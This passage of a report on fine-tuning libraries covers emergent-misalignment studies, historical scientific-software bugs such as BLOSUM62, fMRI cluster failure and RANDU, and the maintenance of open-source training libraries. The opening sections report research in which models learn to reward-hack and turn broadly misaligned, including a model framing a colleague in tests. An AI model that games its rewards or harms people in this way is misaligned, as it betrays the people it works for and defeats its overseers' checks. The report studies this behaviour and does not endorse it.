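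A KL term had a much larger effect on misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no such term. Kaczér and colleagues added one that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to general questions and to questions in the area it was trained on.

| Harmful training data | General, without KL | General, with KL | Same area, without KL | Same area, with KL |
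|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL term removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, although each number comes from a single run. It also made the model worse at learning from its training data. This is welcome when the data is harmful, but the term can also block useful learning. On algebra problems in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary training reached 30% on the first swapped level, while training with the KL term stayed at zero. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the term did no harm and may have helped.

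Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing in 5% of carefully chosen harmless examples, which reduced misalignment about as much without blocking the new task. They also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty, but only on mathematics, where the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. These results don't show that turning the penalty on would make models trained with TRL's GRPO safer.

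### Do safety findings depend on the training setup?

Emergent misalignment has appeared in many models, but often after very similar training. Kaczér and colleagues and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) both used LoRA with a rank of 32, an $\alpha$ of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0001. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same rank and $\alpha$ with a learning rate of 0.00001, copying an earlier study by Turner and colleagues so that the results would be comparable. This is good practice, but studies with such similar settings can't show whether the finding depends on them.

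Runs that share these settings can still differ. The first two studies used rank-stabilized LoRA, which divides $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself. With $\alpha$ = 64 and a rank of 32, the multiplier is 64/√32, or about 11.3, instead of 64/32 = 2. In a library that offers both versions, changing one option makes the same trained matrices affect the model more than five times as strongly.

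Rao and colleagues tested how robust emergent misalignment is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment with LoRA at ranks of 1 and 32. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and the model resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between the misbehavior and a proposed warning sign, the sudden change in LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues had reported.

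The largest discrepancy is between results from a company's in-house system and those from open tools. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models, which consistently cheated but did not consistently become misaligned. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. This step alone increased misalignment in two of the four open models, whereas Anthropic had found that it didn't.

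The training software is only one possible reason. The models, the programming problems and the earlier stages of training also differed, and Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's graders because those graders sometimes marked confused or garbled answers as misaligned. Chance also played a part. In two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in their random seed, the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% and 39% of tests. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes another attempt, in which reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking but not to egregious misalignment.

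Golechha and colleagues also modified TRL's training process. For example, their policy learned from answers generated one step earlier, and they skipped groups in which every answer earned the same reward. They published their settings but not this code, which relies on the institute's internal systems. They expect TRL's standard trainers to give the same results, and anyone with enough GPUs could test this.

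## Earlier cases from scientific software

Fine-tuning libraries are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet how long an error in one can last. Scientists in other fields have relied on shared code since the 1960s, and some of their mistakes are well documented. The five cases below started with a default setting, a bug in a standard table, an assumption built into competing packages, a flawed routine from a large manufacturer, and a small script that chemists passed around. They don't show how common such errors are, because we only know about the ones somebody found.

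### A default in air pollution research

In the 1990s, epidemiologists began to estimate the short-term effect of air pollution by comparing daily deaths with daily pollution levels. Both also vary with the weather and the season, so researchers had to separate these influences. Many used a generalized additive model:

$$\log \mu_t = \alpha + \beta\,\text{PM}_t + s_1(\text{temperature}_t) + s_2(t)$$

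Here $\mu_t$ is the expected number of deaths on day $t$, $\text{PM}_t$ is the amount of small particles in the air, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are smooth curves the software fits to the data. The quantity of interest is $\beta$, the effect of the particles.

Because no formula gives the best fit directly, the `gam` function in S-Plus, a commercial statistics program, adjusted one part of the model at a time and repeated this until the results hardly changed. By default, it stopped when the change fell below 0.001 or after 10 rounds. These defaults were precise enough for many purposes, but the effect of pollution is so small that its estimate could still be far off when the rest of the model had almost stopped changing.

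In *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) measured the error with simulated data based on Pittsburgh. They set the true effect at about 0.5% more deaths for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic meter. With the default settings, the average estimate was 36% or 42% too high, depending on the type of curve. With a limit of $10^{-15}$ and up to 1,000 rounds, the error fell to 7% and 18%.

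They had used the same defaults in their own study of the 90 largest US cities, which had estimated the effect at 0.41%. Stricter settings reduced the estimate to 0.27%, and a simpler model that avoids the problem gave 0.21%. The evidence that pollution kills people remained strong. In *New Problems for an Old Design*, Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) put the probability that the effect is above zero at practically 1 in both the original and the stricter analysis.

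The function had been popular since the mid-1990s, so the problem lasted at least six years or so. The researchers found it while checking how much their results depended on the details of the model. By then, the makers of S-Plus had tightened the defaults in a new version. Samet and colleagues wrote that stricter settings now take little computing time, so the old defaults may date from slower computers.

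*Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004) reports that the discovery delayed a review of particle limits that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was just finishing. The agency identified nearly 40 published articles and asked the researchers to redo their analyses, and a panel appointed by the Health Effects Institute, a research organization, reviewed the results. The function had a second flaw, which changing the settings couldn't fix. It treated smooth curves as straight lines when calculating uncertainty, which made the estimates look too precise. Dominici and colleagues wrote an extended version to correct this.

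### A miscalculated table that became the standard

Biologists often search databases for proteins related to the one they are studying. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a search program compares two chains by lining them up and adding a score for each pair of amino acids. The scores come from a table, and the default table in BLAST, a very widely used search program, is BLOSUM62. Each score is

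$$s_{ij} = 2\log_2\frac{q_{ij}}{e_{ij}}$$

rounded to a whole number, where $q_{ij}$ is how often amino acids $i$ and $j$ line up in related proteins and $e_{ij}$ is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that occurs four times as often as chance predicts scores +4, and one that occurs half as often scores −2.

Steven and Jorja Henikoff published the BLOSUM62 table in 1992. Their method groups sequences that are at least 62% identical and counts each group as one, so near-copies of a protein don't dominate the result. In 2008, Mark Styczynski and colleagues reported that the program did this incorrectly. They had noticed the errors while studying how the underlying database changed over time. Charles (2008) quotes the start of their letter in *The BLOSUM62 matrices have been buggy for 15 years*, a post to a Debian mailing list. In that passage, they call the published tables "quite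 different" from the intended ones and add that the incorrect tables performed better.

Hess, Keul and colleagues (2016), in *Addressing inaccuracies in BLOSUM computation improves homology search performance*, found that the program also rounded down the number of matches it required to group sequences. In a stretch of 93 amino acids, a 62% threshold is 57.66 matches, but the program grouped sequences with only 57, or 61.3%. Fixing both errors changed about 15% of the scores in a comparable table. Styczynski and colleagues had tested their correction on one database, while Hess and colleagues used 51. The tables Hess and colleagues corrected did at least as well as the originals in about three quarters of these tests, so the bug's apparent benefit may have been specific to the first test.

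*RBLOSUM performs better than CorBLOSUM with lesser error per query* favored the 2008 correction over the 2016 one. *Much ado about nothing* (2026) found no significant gain from either, and most of the tables it tested came within 2% of BLOSUM62 at finding related proteins. Biologists therefore have little reason to give up BLOSUM62, which makes their results comparable with decades of earlier work.

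Similarly, many projects copied the k3 penalty in reinforcement learning, and researchers still disagree about whether the correct gradient works better.

### Three brain-imaging packages with the same assumption

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels separately at the usual 5% level, about 5,000 will look active by chance. One common solution is to keep only the voxels that pass a threshold, then check whether any cluster of neighboring voxels is larger than chance would produce. This check requires a model of how noise is related across voxels.

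Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They drew two groups at random and had the software look for a difference in brain activity between them. There was no real difference, so only 5% of these analyses should have found one. With a lenient first threshold of 0.01, as many as 60% did. They ran almost two million such analyses with different settings, and the published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covers three million.

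All three packages modeled the correlation between voxels as falling with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, in the same way throughout the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more strongly correlated than this, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the model predicts. SPM and FSL calculated the chance of a large cluster from the same theory. AFNI used simulations instead, but its simulated noise had the same Gaussian shape. The packages therefore shared the error, even though they were written separately and AFNI used a different method.

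A permutation test avoids the assumption. It shuffles people between the two groups many times and records how large the clusters get. Its error rate was close to 5% when comparing two groups, but it did less well in some tests of a single group.

Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's simulation program. It made large clusters look rarer than they were. In one example, the repaired program required clusters to be 15% larger.

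The case also provides some of the best evidence that people keep default settings. Eklund and colleagues cite a review of 484 studies that recorded which first threshold researchers had used:

| Package | Default threshold | Most common threshold | Share of the package's studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 70% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 65% |
| AFNI | none | 0.005 | 40% |

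Only about 5% of SPM studies used 0.01, compared with 65% of FSL studies. The packages' different defaults are the most obvious explanation for such a large gap, though researchers may also have copied settings from colleagues who used the same package.

The published paper originally said that the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. The Register (2016) compared this to "making a bonfire of thousands of scientific papers". Nichols soon regretted the number, which was an estimate of the entire literature. He estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that about 15,000 papers had used this kind of cluster test, about 3,500 of them with the lenient threshold. Another 13,000 had not corrected at all for testing many voxels, which is worse. The journal at first refused to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but then agreed to print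 it.

The packages' developers disputed other points. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) replied on behalf of SPM that the method fails only with a low first threshold, and that this was already well known. But the low threshold was FSL's default, so most FSL users were exposed to the problem anyway. AFNI's developers argued that Eklund and colleagues had greatly overstated the effect of the bug. They also added permutation-based tests and a more realistic noise model, which Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*.

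After critics called the original test designs unrealistic, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested new ones and found essentially the same result. By then, users of all three packages could run permutation tests. AFNI's better noise model is optional, and *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) used it.

The Stanford Center for Reproducible Neuroscience's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015) points out that the field took more than twenty years to discover the problem, and could do so only because many laboratories had made their scans public. It also describes a growing number of papers that used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis but switched to AFNI for the final correction. AFNI's correction was too weak, so it gave more positive findings. Researchers who prefer the tool that gives them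 better results can favor a fault without knowing about it.

### A random number generator with a pattern

Many scientific simulations need random numbers, and in the 1960s IBM distributed a routine called RANDU to produce them. It starts from an odd whole number and repeatedly calculates

$$x_{n+1} = 65539\,x_n \bmod 2^{31}$$

where "mod" means keeping only the remainder after division by $2^{31}$. Dividing each result by $2^{31}$ gives a number $u_n$ between 0 and 1. The multiplier is $2^{16}+3$, which made the multiplication fast on the computers of the time.

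This choice also created a pattern. Squaring the multiplier gives $2^{32} + 6 \times 65539 - 9$, and the first term disappears because it is a multiple of $2^{31}$. Therefore

$$x_{n+2} = 6x_{n+1} - 9x_n \bmod 2^{31}$$

Starting from 1, for example, the next two numbers are 65,539 and 6 × 65,539 − 9 = 393,225. Since every two successive numbers determine the next in this way, $u_{n+2} - 6u_{n+1} + 9u_n$ is always a whole number. Each $u$ is between 0 and 1, so that whole number can only be one of the 15 values from −5 to 9. If a simulation uses three successive numbers as the coordinates of a point in a cube, every point therefore falls on one of 15 parallel planes.

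George Marsaglia proved in 1968 that all generators of this type have such planes. But a generator of this size can have up to 2,344, so RANDU was exceptionally bad. The computer scientist Donald Knuth called it "truly horrible". A user who checked only single numbers or pairs would have found nothing wrong. Programmers kept using RANDU into the 1970s, and nobody seems to have worked out how many published simulations it affected. Mathematicians now check generators in several dimensions with the spectral test, which measures the gaps between the planes.

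### A script that depended on the operating system

Small pieces of shared code can cause trouble too. Chemists published the Willoughby–Hoye scripts in 2014 to help identify molecules. The scripts use the output of chemical simulations to predict a proposed structure's NMR signals, which chemists compare with laboratory measurements. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the prediction is an average weighted toward shapes with lower energy.

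Suppose a molecule spends 80% of its time in a shape with a signal at 170 and 20% in a shape with a signal at 180. The correct average is 172. If the script matches each shape's signal with the other shape's energy, it gets 178.

Mismatches could happen because the script relied on its input files being in the right order but listed them with `glob`, a Python function that returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the results for one case, none of which looks obviously wrong: the correct value of 173.2 on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS, 172.7 on a newer macOS, and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux.

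Chemists in Hawaii studying compounds from a cyanobacterium discovered the problem in 2019, when they got different values on different computers. They changed the scripts to sort the files and, according to ChemistryViews, to alert users to potential problems. The header of *nmr-data_compilation.py* dates the original script to August 2013 and the sorting fix to August 2019 (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019).

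Patrick Willoughby explained that the operating system had handled the sorting when the scripts were new. *Bug In Python Script May Have Affected Hundreds Of Studies*, a mailing list post, objects that this was never true on Linux and that Python's documentation warns the order can vary. Both could be right, since code can work for years by luck if its author runs it on only one system.

It is hard to tell how many results were wrong. Chemistry World reported more than 150 citations of the scripts but noted that some of the citing studies probably hadn't used them. Authors also seldom state which operating system they used, so readers usually can't tell whether a paper was affected.

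### Why BLAS and LAPACK are dependable

The linear algebra libraries BLAS and LAPACK are a more encouraging example. BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) handles operations such as multiplying matrices, and LAPACK uses these to solve larger problems, such as systems of equations. Scientific software has relied on both for decades, and PyTorch can use them for calculations on CPUs.

BLAS is above all a specified interface. The standard from the BLAS Technical Forum defines how a program calls each routine and what the routine must compute. The best-known one, for example, calculates

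$$C \leftarrow \alpha AB + \beta C$$

for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A chip maker can write a faster version for its own hardware, and programs that use the routine don't have to change. A LAPACK installation guide explains that the developers left most of the computation to BLAS for this reason.

The specification also made several implementations practical. The forum credits universities, companies and public research bodies with writing the reference versions. Netlib, a public software archive, distributes a free one. In a 2005 interview for the Computer History Museum, Jack Dongarra, one of the main developers, discusses ATLAS, which automatically generates a fast version for a particular machine. A National Science Foundation grant lists Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and IBM among the companies that have adopted or supported LAPACK and its relatives. Grant texts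 tend to be promotional, but this list is plausible because such companies ship their own versions.

The developers tested LAPACK openly from the start. Anderson and Dongarra, in *Results from the Initial Release of LAPACK*, describe sending the first release to test sites in April and May 1989, and they published a list of the known bugs in both libraries. Netlib's account of LAPACK also mentions an extensive set of test programs. Such tests are possible because it's easy to check an answer. If a routine claims that $x$ solves $Ax = b$, a test can multiply $A$ by $x$ and see how far the result is from $b$:

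$$\frac{\lVert b - Ax \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

This should be about as small as rounding errors allow, and the tester doesn't need to know the solution in advance.

The National Science Foundation helped fund the first release of LAPACK, and later helped fund BLAS together with the US Department of Energy. The forum that wrote the BLAS standard had no direct funding and relied on donated time. It is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most, because BLAS and LAPACK had all of them.

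### What carries over to fine-tuning libraries

Some parts of a fine-tuning library are as easy to specify and test as linear algebra. For a given model, batch and formula, the loss and its gradient have definite values. Developers could agree on a precise definition of each version of GRPO, including how it averages the loss, and publish small examples with the correct results. Splitting a batch into smaller pieces shouldn't change the gradient, so a simple test comparing the gradients with and without splitting could have caught the DeepSpeed bug.

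Nobody knows in advance how good a trained model should be, so a supervised baseline of 48 looks just as believable as one of 54. The pollution and brain-imaging researchers got around this problem by creating cases in which they knew the answer. A similar test is possible here: if every answer earns the same reward and there is no KL penalty, GRPO's loss should leave the weights unchanged. But a library could pass this test and still have other faults, just as RANDU looked fine to anyone who checked only pairs of numbers.

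Comparing separate implementations reveals only the errors they don't share. It worked for supervised fine-tuning, where verl's results showed what OpenRLHF's should have been. It would not have exposed PPO's division by answer length, because the popular implementations shared it. The PPO error is closer to the brain-imaging case, in which three packages relied on the same wrong assumption.

Standards that work for linear algebra can be too loose for reinforcement learning. Two correct implementations of BLAS may give results that differ in the last digits. This is harmless in most scientific work, but similar differences between a rollout engine and a trainer can ruin a long run.

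Fine-tuning methods also change much faster than linear algebra routines. Matrix multiplication has kept the same definition since BLAS first appeared in 1979, whereas TRL's maintainers changed GRPO's default objective less than two years after the method was published. A committee that spent several years on a standard could easily finish after most people had switched to newer methods. It would probably do better to standardize the parts that change slowly, such as data formats and batch handling.

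Rapid change may also limit the damage from a bug, since people soon replace the code. The DeepSpeed bug lasted about a year and a half, compared with 15 years for the errors in BLOSUM62 and AFNI. But this comparison is biased in favor of fine-tuning libraries, which are too new to have had a bug for 15 years. People also keep using some projects after their developers stop maintaining them.

Correcting published results may be harder than correcting the code. The EPA needed the pollution estimates for a legal review and could ask researchers to redo them. No agency has a comparable role for papers on fine-tuning, and repeating a large training run costs far more than repeating a statistical analysis. Fine-tuning researchers often have the advantage of working with public models and datasets, while the original data from brain-imaging studies were often unavailable. But to repeat a run, they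 also need the exact versions of the library and the software it depends on, and sometimes the number of examples on each GPU.

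## Who maintains the libraries and what happens when they stop

A bug fix reaches a library's users only if a maintainer accepts it. Companies pay for most maintenance of fine-tuning libraries, and several have stopped within about two years. The code then stays public, but nobody updates it for new models or fixes its remaining bugs.

### Who runs the main libraries

| Library | Who controls the code | Who supports the work |
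|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which employs the lead maintainers |
| verl | verl-project, a separate GitHub organization | ByteDance, with help from other companies and universities |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Unsloth | Unsloth, a startup led by the brothers Daniel and Michael Han | The startup |
| LLaMA-Factory | Yaowei Zheng, through a personal account | Unclear; a software company, Warp, is a sponsor |
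| OpenRLHF | The OpenRLHF team | Volunteers, donations and some donated GPU time |

Even in large projects, a few people do much of the work. By late summer 2025, 404 people had opened pull requests in TRL, according to ecosyste.ms. Quentin Gallouédec had opened 351 of the 1,331 pull requests, or 26%, and the next most active person had opened 85. But other Hugging Face employees carried on with TRL after Nathan Lambert and Shengyi Huang, both on its author list, left for the Allen Institute for AI.

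In January 2026, verl's developers moved its code out of a ByteDance account, according to its package page. The move doesn't show that ByteDance gave up control, and Pan still described the company as verl's maintainer in October. An older project page lists about 25 companies, universities and other groups that use verl or contribute to it, without separating users from contributors. Outside contributors added most of the recent methods in verl and NeMo-RL, but some of them may work for ByteDance or NVIDIA, so their share of the work doesn't show how independent the libraries are from those companies.

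LLaMA-Factory began as largely one person's work. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* credits Zheng with 1,900 of the project's 2,795 commits (recorded changes to the code), or 68%. In the year to November 2026, 92 people made 294 commits, and the most active made only about 15% of them. Zheng's Hugging Face profile lists Beihang University and Alibaba's Qwen among Zheng's organizations but doesn't show who pays for the work.

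OpenRLHF has no company behind it. People who want to join the team write to a personal Gmail address, and the project page asks for donations through Open Collective, a site that handles money for community projects. The company Netmind.AI provided GPUs for developing one feature. In a count by Ecosyste.ms from early 2025 or earlier, 41 people had made 852 commits, and one of them had made 49% of the total.

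Some people work on several libraries, so one person changing jobs could affect more than one project. Xibin Wu is an author of both OpenRLHF and verl, and Zilin Zhu, another OpenRLHF author, leads the development of slime. Zheng has also opened 17 pull requests in verl, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / hiyouga issue stats*.

### How to compute a truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of contributors whose departure would stall a project. The name comes from the question of how many people a truck would have to hit. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it from a project's history. Their method first decides who knows each file well, using a score from earlier research on how well programmers know code:

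$$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,\text{FA} + 0.164\,\text{DL} - 0.321\ln(1 + \text{AC})$$

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes they have made to it, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. A person counts as an author of the file if their DOA is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest DOA for that file.

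Suppose Ana creates a file and later changes it five times, Ben changes it ten times and Cleo once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cleo 2.57, so Ana and Ben are the file's authors. If both leave, the file has no author.

The method then removes the person who is an author of the most files, then the person with the next most, and so on. It stops when more than half of the files have no remaining author. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

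Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of one or two in 65% of them. They also asked developers from 67 projects about the results. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them.

A proper calculation for a fine-tuning library requires the history of every file. A cruder version finds the smallest number of people who together made more than half of all commits. The torchtune counts come from Ecosyste.ms' *torchtune*.

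| Library | Period | People responsible for more than half of the commits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory | From the start to November 2026 | 1 |
| LLaMA-Factory | Year to November 2026 | At least 4 |
| OpenRLHF | From the start to early 2025 or before | Probably 2 |
| torchtune | From the start to about mid-2025 | 5 |

LLaMA-Factory's two results depend heavily on the period measured. Over its full history, the project appears entirely dependent on Zheng, but other people have done most of the recent work. The file-based method is also slow to reflect changes in who does the work. Someone who created a file and never touched it again can still count as one of its authors until other people have changed it about 30 times.

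Neither calculation accounts for who can merge changes or publish a new version. Zheng still owns the account that hosts LLaMA-Factory, no matter how many people write its code. Commits also don't record the work of reviewing code and answering questions, and they are weaker evidence of what a person knows when an AI system wrote the change.

Torchtune had the best result in the table, but most of its main contributors worked for the same company. The seven people who announced its end had made about 60% of its commits. A truck factor counts five employees of one company as five separate risks, although their employer can reassign all of them at once.

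### Paid and unpaid maintenance

*Roads and Bridges* (2016), Nadia Eghbal's report for the Ford Foundation, argues for treating open-source software as infrastructure. Like a road, a shared library is useful to many people who have little reason to pay for its upkeep. Companies build products on it without a contract, and its maintainers may not know which companies use it. New projects attract volunteers more easily than repairs to old ones do, so a library can become more important while fewer people look after it.

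Surveys suggest that most maintainers work without pay. Tidelift, a company that sold support for open-source packages and paid their maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. About 60% said they were unpaid, and about the same share had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the subject, and people who feel overworked may have been more likely to respond.

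These figures don't describe the typical fine-tuning library. Hugging Face, ByteDance and NVIDIA pay people to work on theirs. OpenRLHF fits Eghbal's description better, though some of its contributors may work on it during paid hours. Its list of users includes ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated in the Harvard working paper *The Value of Open Source Software* that rewriting all widely used open-source code once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much. The larger number is in one sense an upper estimate, because companies without a free package would often buy a product or share the cost of writing one.

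They also found that about 5% of the developers had created 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value. Losing a few developers can therefore matter far more to a shared library than the cost of employing them suggests. Most of that value goes to companies that already have the code, so it isn't money available to pay the developers.

### Heartbleed

The best-known failure of underfunded code is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, which websites use to encrypt their connections with visitors. The faulty code handled a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that the other is still connected. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back.

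OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send 5 bytes, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the 5 bytes followed by 59,995 bytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret key that protected the site's traffic. A doctoral student contributed the code, and an OpenSSL developer reviewed it before accepting it at the end of 2011. The flaw reached users in March 2012 and remained in OpenSSL until April 2014, when about half a million websites were vulnerable.

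Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote afterwards that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from contracts, but only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Marquess thought it needed at least six. Within weeks, a dozen technology companies had joined the Linux Foundation's new Core Infrastructure Initiative, each pledging at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and helped fund an audit of the code.

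More money might not have prevented the bug. More reviewers would have had a better chance of finding it, but the mistake was small and had already passed one review. Microsoft's support for DeepSpeed didn't prevent the lost-gradient bug. Funding pays for maintainers' time, but they also have to spend that time checking old code instead of adding features.

### What usually happens to abandoned projects

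Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*. They counted a project as abandoned when all the developers in its truck factor had left, which had happened to 315 projects (16%). New developers later took over 128 of these, but the other 187, about one in ten of all the projects studied, remained abandoned.

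Most of the people who took over had used the software themselves. They said the main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the original code. Without that permission, a newcomer has to start a copy, called a fork, under another name and persuade users to switch.

Besides losing developers, projects can fail because a stronger competitor replaces them. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), Coelho and Valente examined 104 failed projects and found that this was the most common reason, accounting for 27 of them. It seems especially relevant to fine-tuning libraries, which have overtaken one another quickly. Users of a library that fails this way can at least switch to the better one.

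A clear announcement also helps projects move off an abandoned package. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) studied widely used JavaScript packages in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*. Many projects kept depending on abandoned packages, but removal was significantly faster when the maintainers had explicitly announced the abandonment.

### Fine-tuning libraries that stopped

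| Library | Main backer | End of active work | Successor from the same backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| trlX | CarperAI, a research group supported by Stability AI | Last release in June 2023 | None |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Microsoft | Faded without a clear end date | None |
| NeMo-Aligner | NVIDIA | 2025 | NeMo-RL |
| torchtune | Meta | 2025 | torchforge |
| torchforge | Meta | Paused by mid-2026 | TorchTitan |

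CarperAI developed trlX to train larger models than TRL could handle at the time. trlX's last release came out less than a month after the DPO paper, so users who wanted DPO had to switch to another library. Moving the models was fairly easy because trlX worked with Hugging Face's model format, but moving the training scripts was harder because other libraries had different trainers and settings. Switching was harder still for people who used ILQL, a method for reinforcement learning from existing data, because TRL doesn't seem to have an equivalent trainer.

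Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023 as an example application for DeepSpeed. It reproduced the sequence of supervised training, reward modeling and PPO that OpenAI had described. DeepSpeed continued, but DeepSpeed-Chat didn't keep up with newer methods. OpenRLHF's developers say they referred to DeepSpeed-Chat's code design early on, and verl's developers list it as an inspiration, along with NeMo-Aligner and OpenRLHF.

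NVIDIA replaced NeMo-Aligner with NeMo-RL and switched to the new library for its own models. The two libraries organize training differently. NeMo-Aligner required models in NVIDIA's own format, whereas NeMo-RL loads Hugging Face models directly. To switch, users had to convert older models and rewrite their configurations.

### Torchtune and its short-lived successor

Meta's PyTorch team started torchtune in late 2023 to make fine-tuning possible for people who couldn't afford much cloud computing. It could train all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. By mid-2025, torchtune had 21 training recipes and more than 150 contributors.

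The torchtune team then stopped active development "effective immediately". In *The future of torchtune*, ebsmothers cited the growing scale of training and users' interest in agents and reinforcement learning. The team promised critical bug fixes and security patches during 2025, but no new features. It also promised a new product in a separate repository and offered to help users move.

That product was torchforge, which PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) announced on 22 October. PyTorch says Stanford and the cloud company CoreWeave helped test it on 512 GPUs. It was designed for large-scale reinforcement learning, and even the GRPO example in meta-pytorch's *torchforge* needs at least two GPUs. That made it a poor replacement for anyone who had chosen torchtune because it ran on a single GPU. The developers also warned that torchforge was experimental and that its interfaces might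 change.

By mid-2026, Meta had paused torchforge too. The cloud provider Spheron warned readers to consider the pause before using torchforge in production. According to SourcePulse's *torchforge by meta-pytorch*, the work moved to TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for training large models. Anyone who had followed Meta's advice to leave torchtune for torchforge now faced a second move after about a year.

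Many people kept using torchtune. It had 696,465 downloads a month around September 2025 and a little over half as many the following March, which suggests that some users or automated systems had switched. PyTorch's own documentation still recommended torchtune in June 2026, when Anai-Guo submitted *remove deprecated torchtune references in QLoRA and float8 sections*, a pull request to remove those recommendations.

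An old copy of torchtune still runs if the user also keeps compatible versions of PyTorch and other packages. But torchtune contains its own code for each type of model, and Qwen3 was among the last to be added, in May 2025. A user who wants to train a later model with a different design has to write that code or switch libraries. Users who stay with torchtune also keep its 2025 methods and defaults, including any bugs that nobody has fixed.

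### From Gym to Gymnasium

Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016, is the longest-running example of a handover in reinforcement learning. It provided a common interface between a learning program and a task, such as a video game or simulated robot. The program passes its chosen action to a function named `step`, which returns the result. Thousands of projects came to rely on this interface.

OpenAI gradually stopped maintaining Gym. In 2021 it let Jordan Terry, then a doctoral student, take over the work with a group of volunteers, but it kept ownership of the project. In October 2022 the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, and continued development in a fork called Gymnasium. They had to ask users to install a package with a new name because OpenAI still controlled the old one.

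For users of Gym's latest version, switching to Gymnasium could be as simple as replacing `import gym` with `import gymnasium as gym`. But many people were using older versions, and the interface had changed shortly before the fork. The old `step` function returned four values, including `done`, which was true whenever an attempt ended. The new one returns five, replacing `done` with `terminated`, for an attempt that really ended, and `truncated`, for one that a time limit cut off.

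This affects what an agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward $r$ and the value $V(s')$ of the situation it leads to:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the attempt terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the robot could stay upright indefinitely, so $V(s') = 100$. If a time limit stops it, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. Old Gym recorded the difference in an additional field, but programs could easily ignore it.

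Updating an old script therefore meant adding a fifth variable and checking every place where the script used `done`. Libraries also had to change. Stable Baselines3 switched to Gymnasium in 2023, and Farama provided a tool, Shimmy, to convert tasks that still used Gym. A different default time limit could also change an experiment's scores, as the Atlantis results showed.

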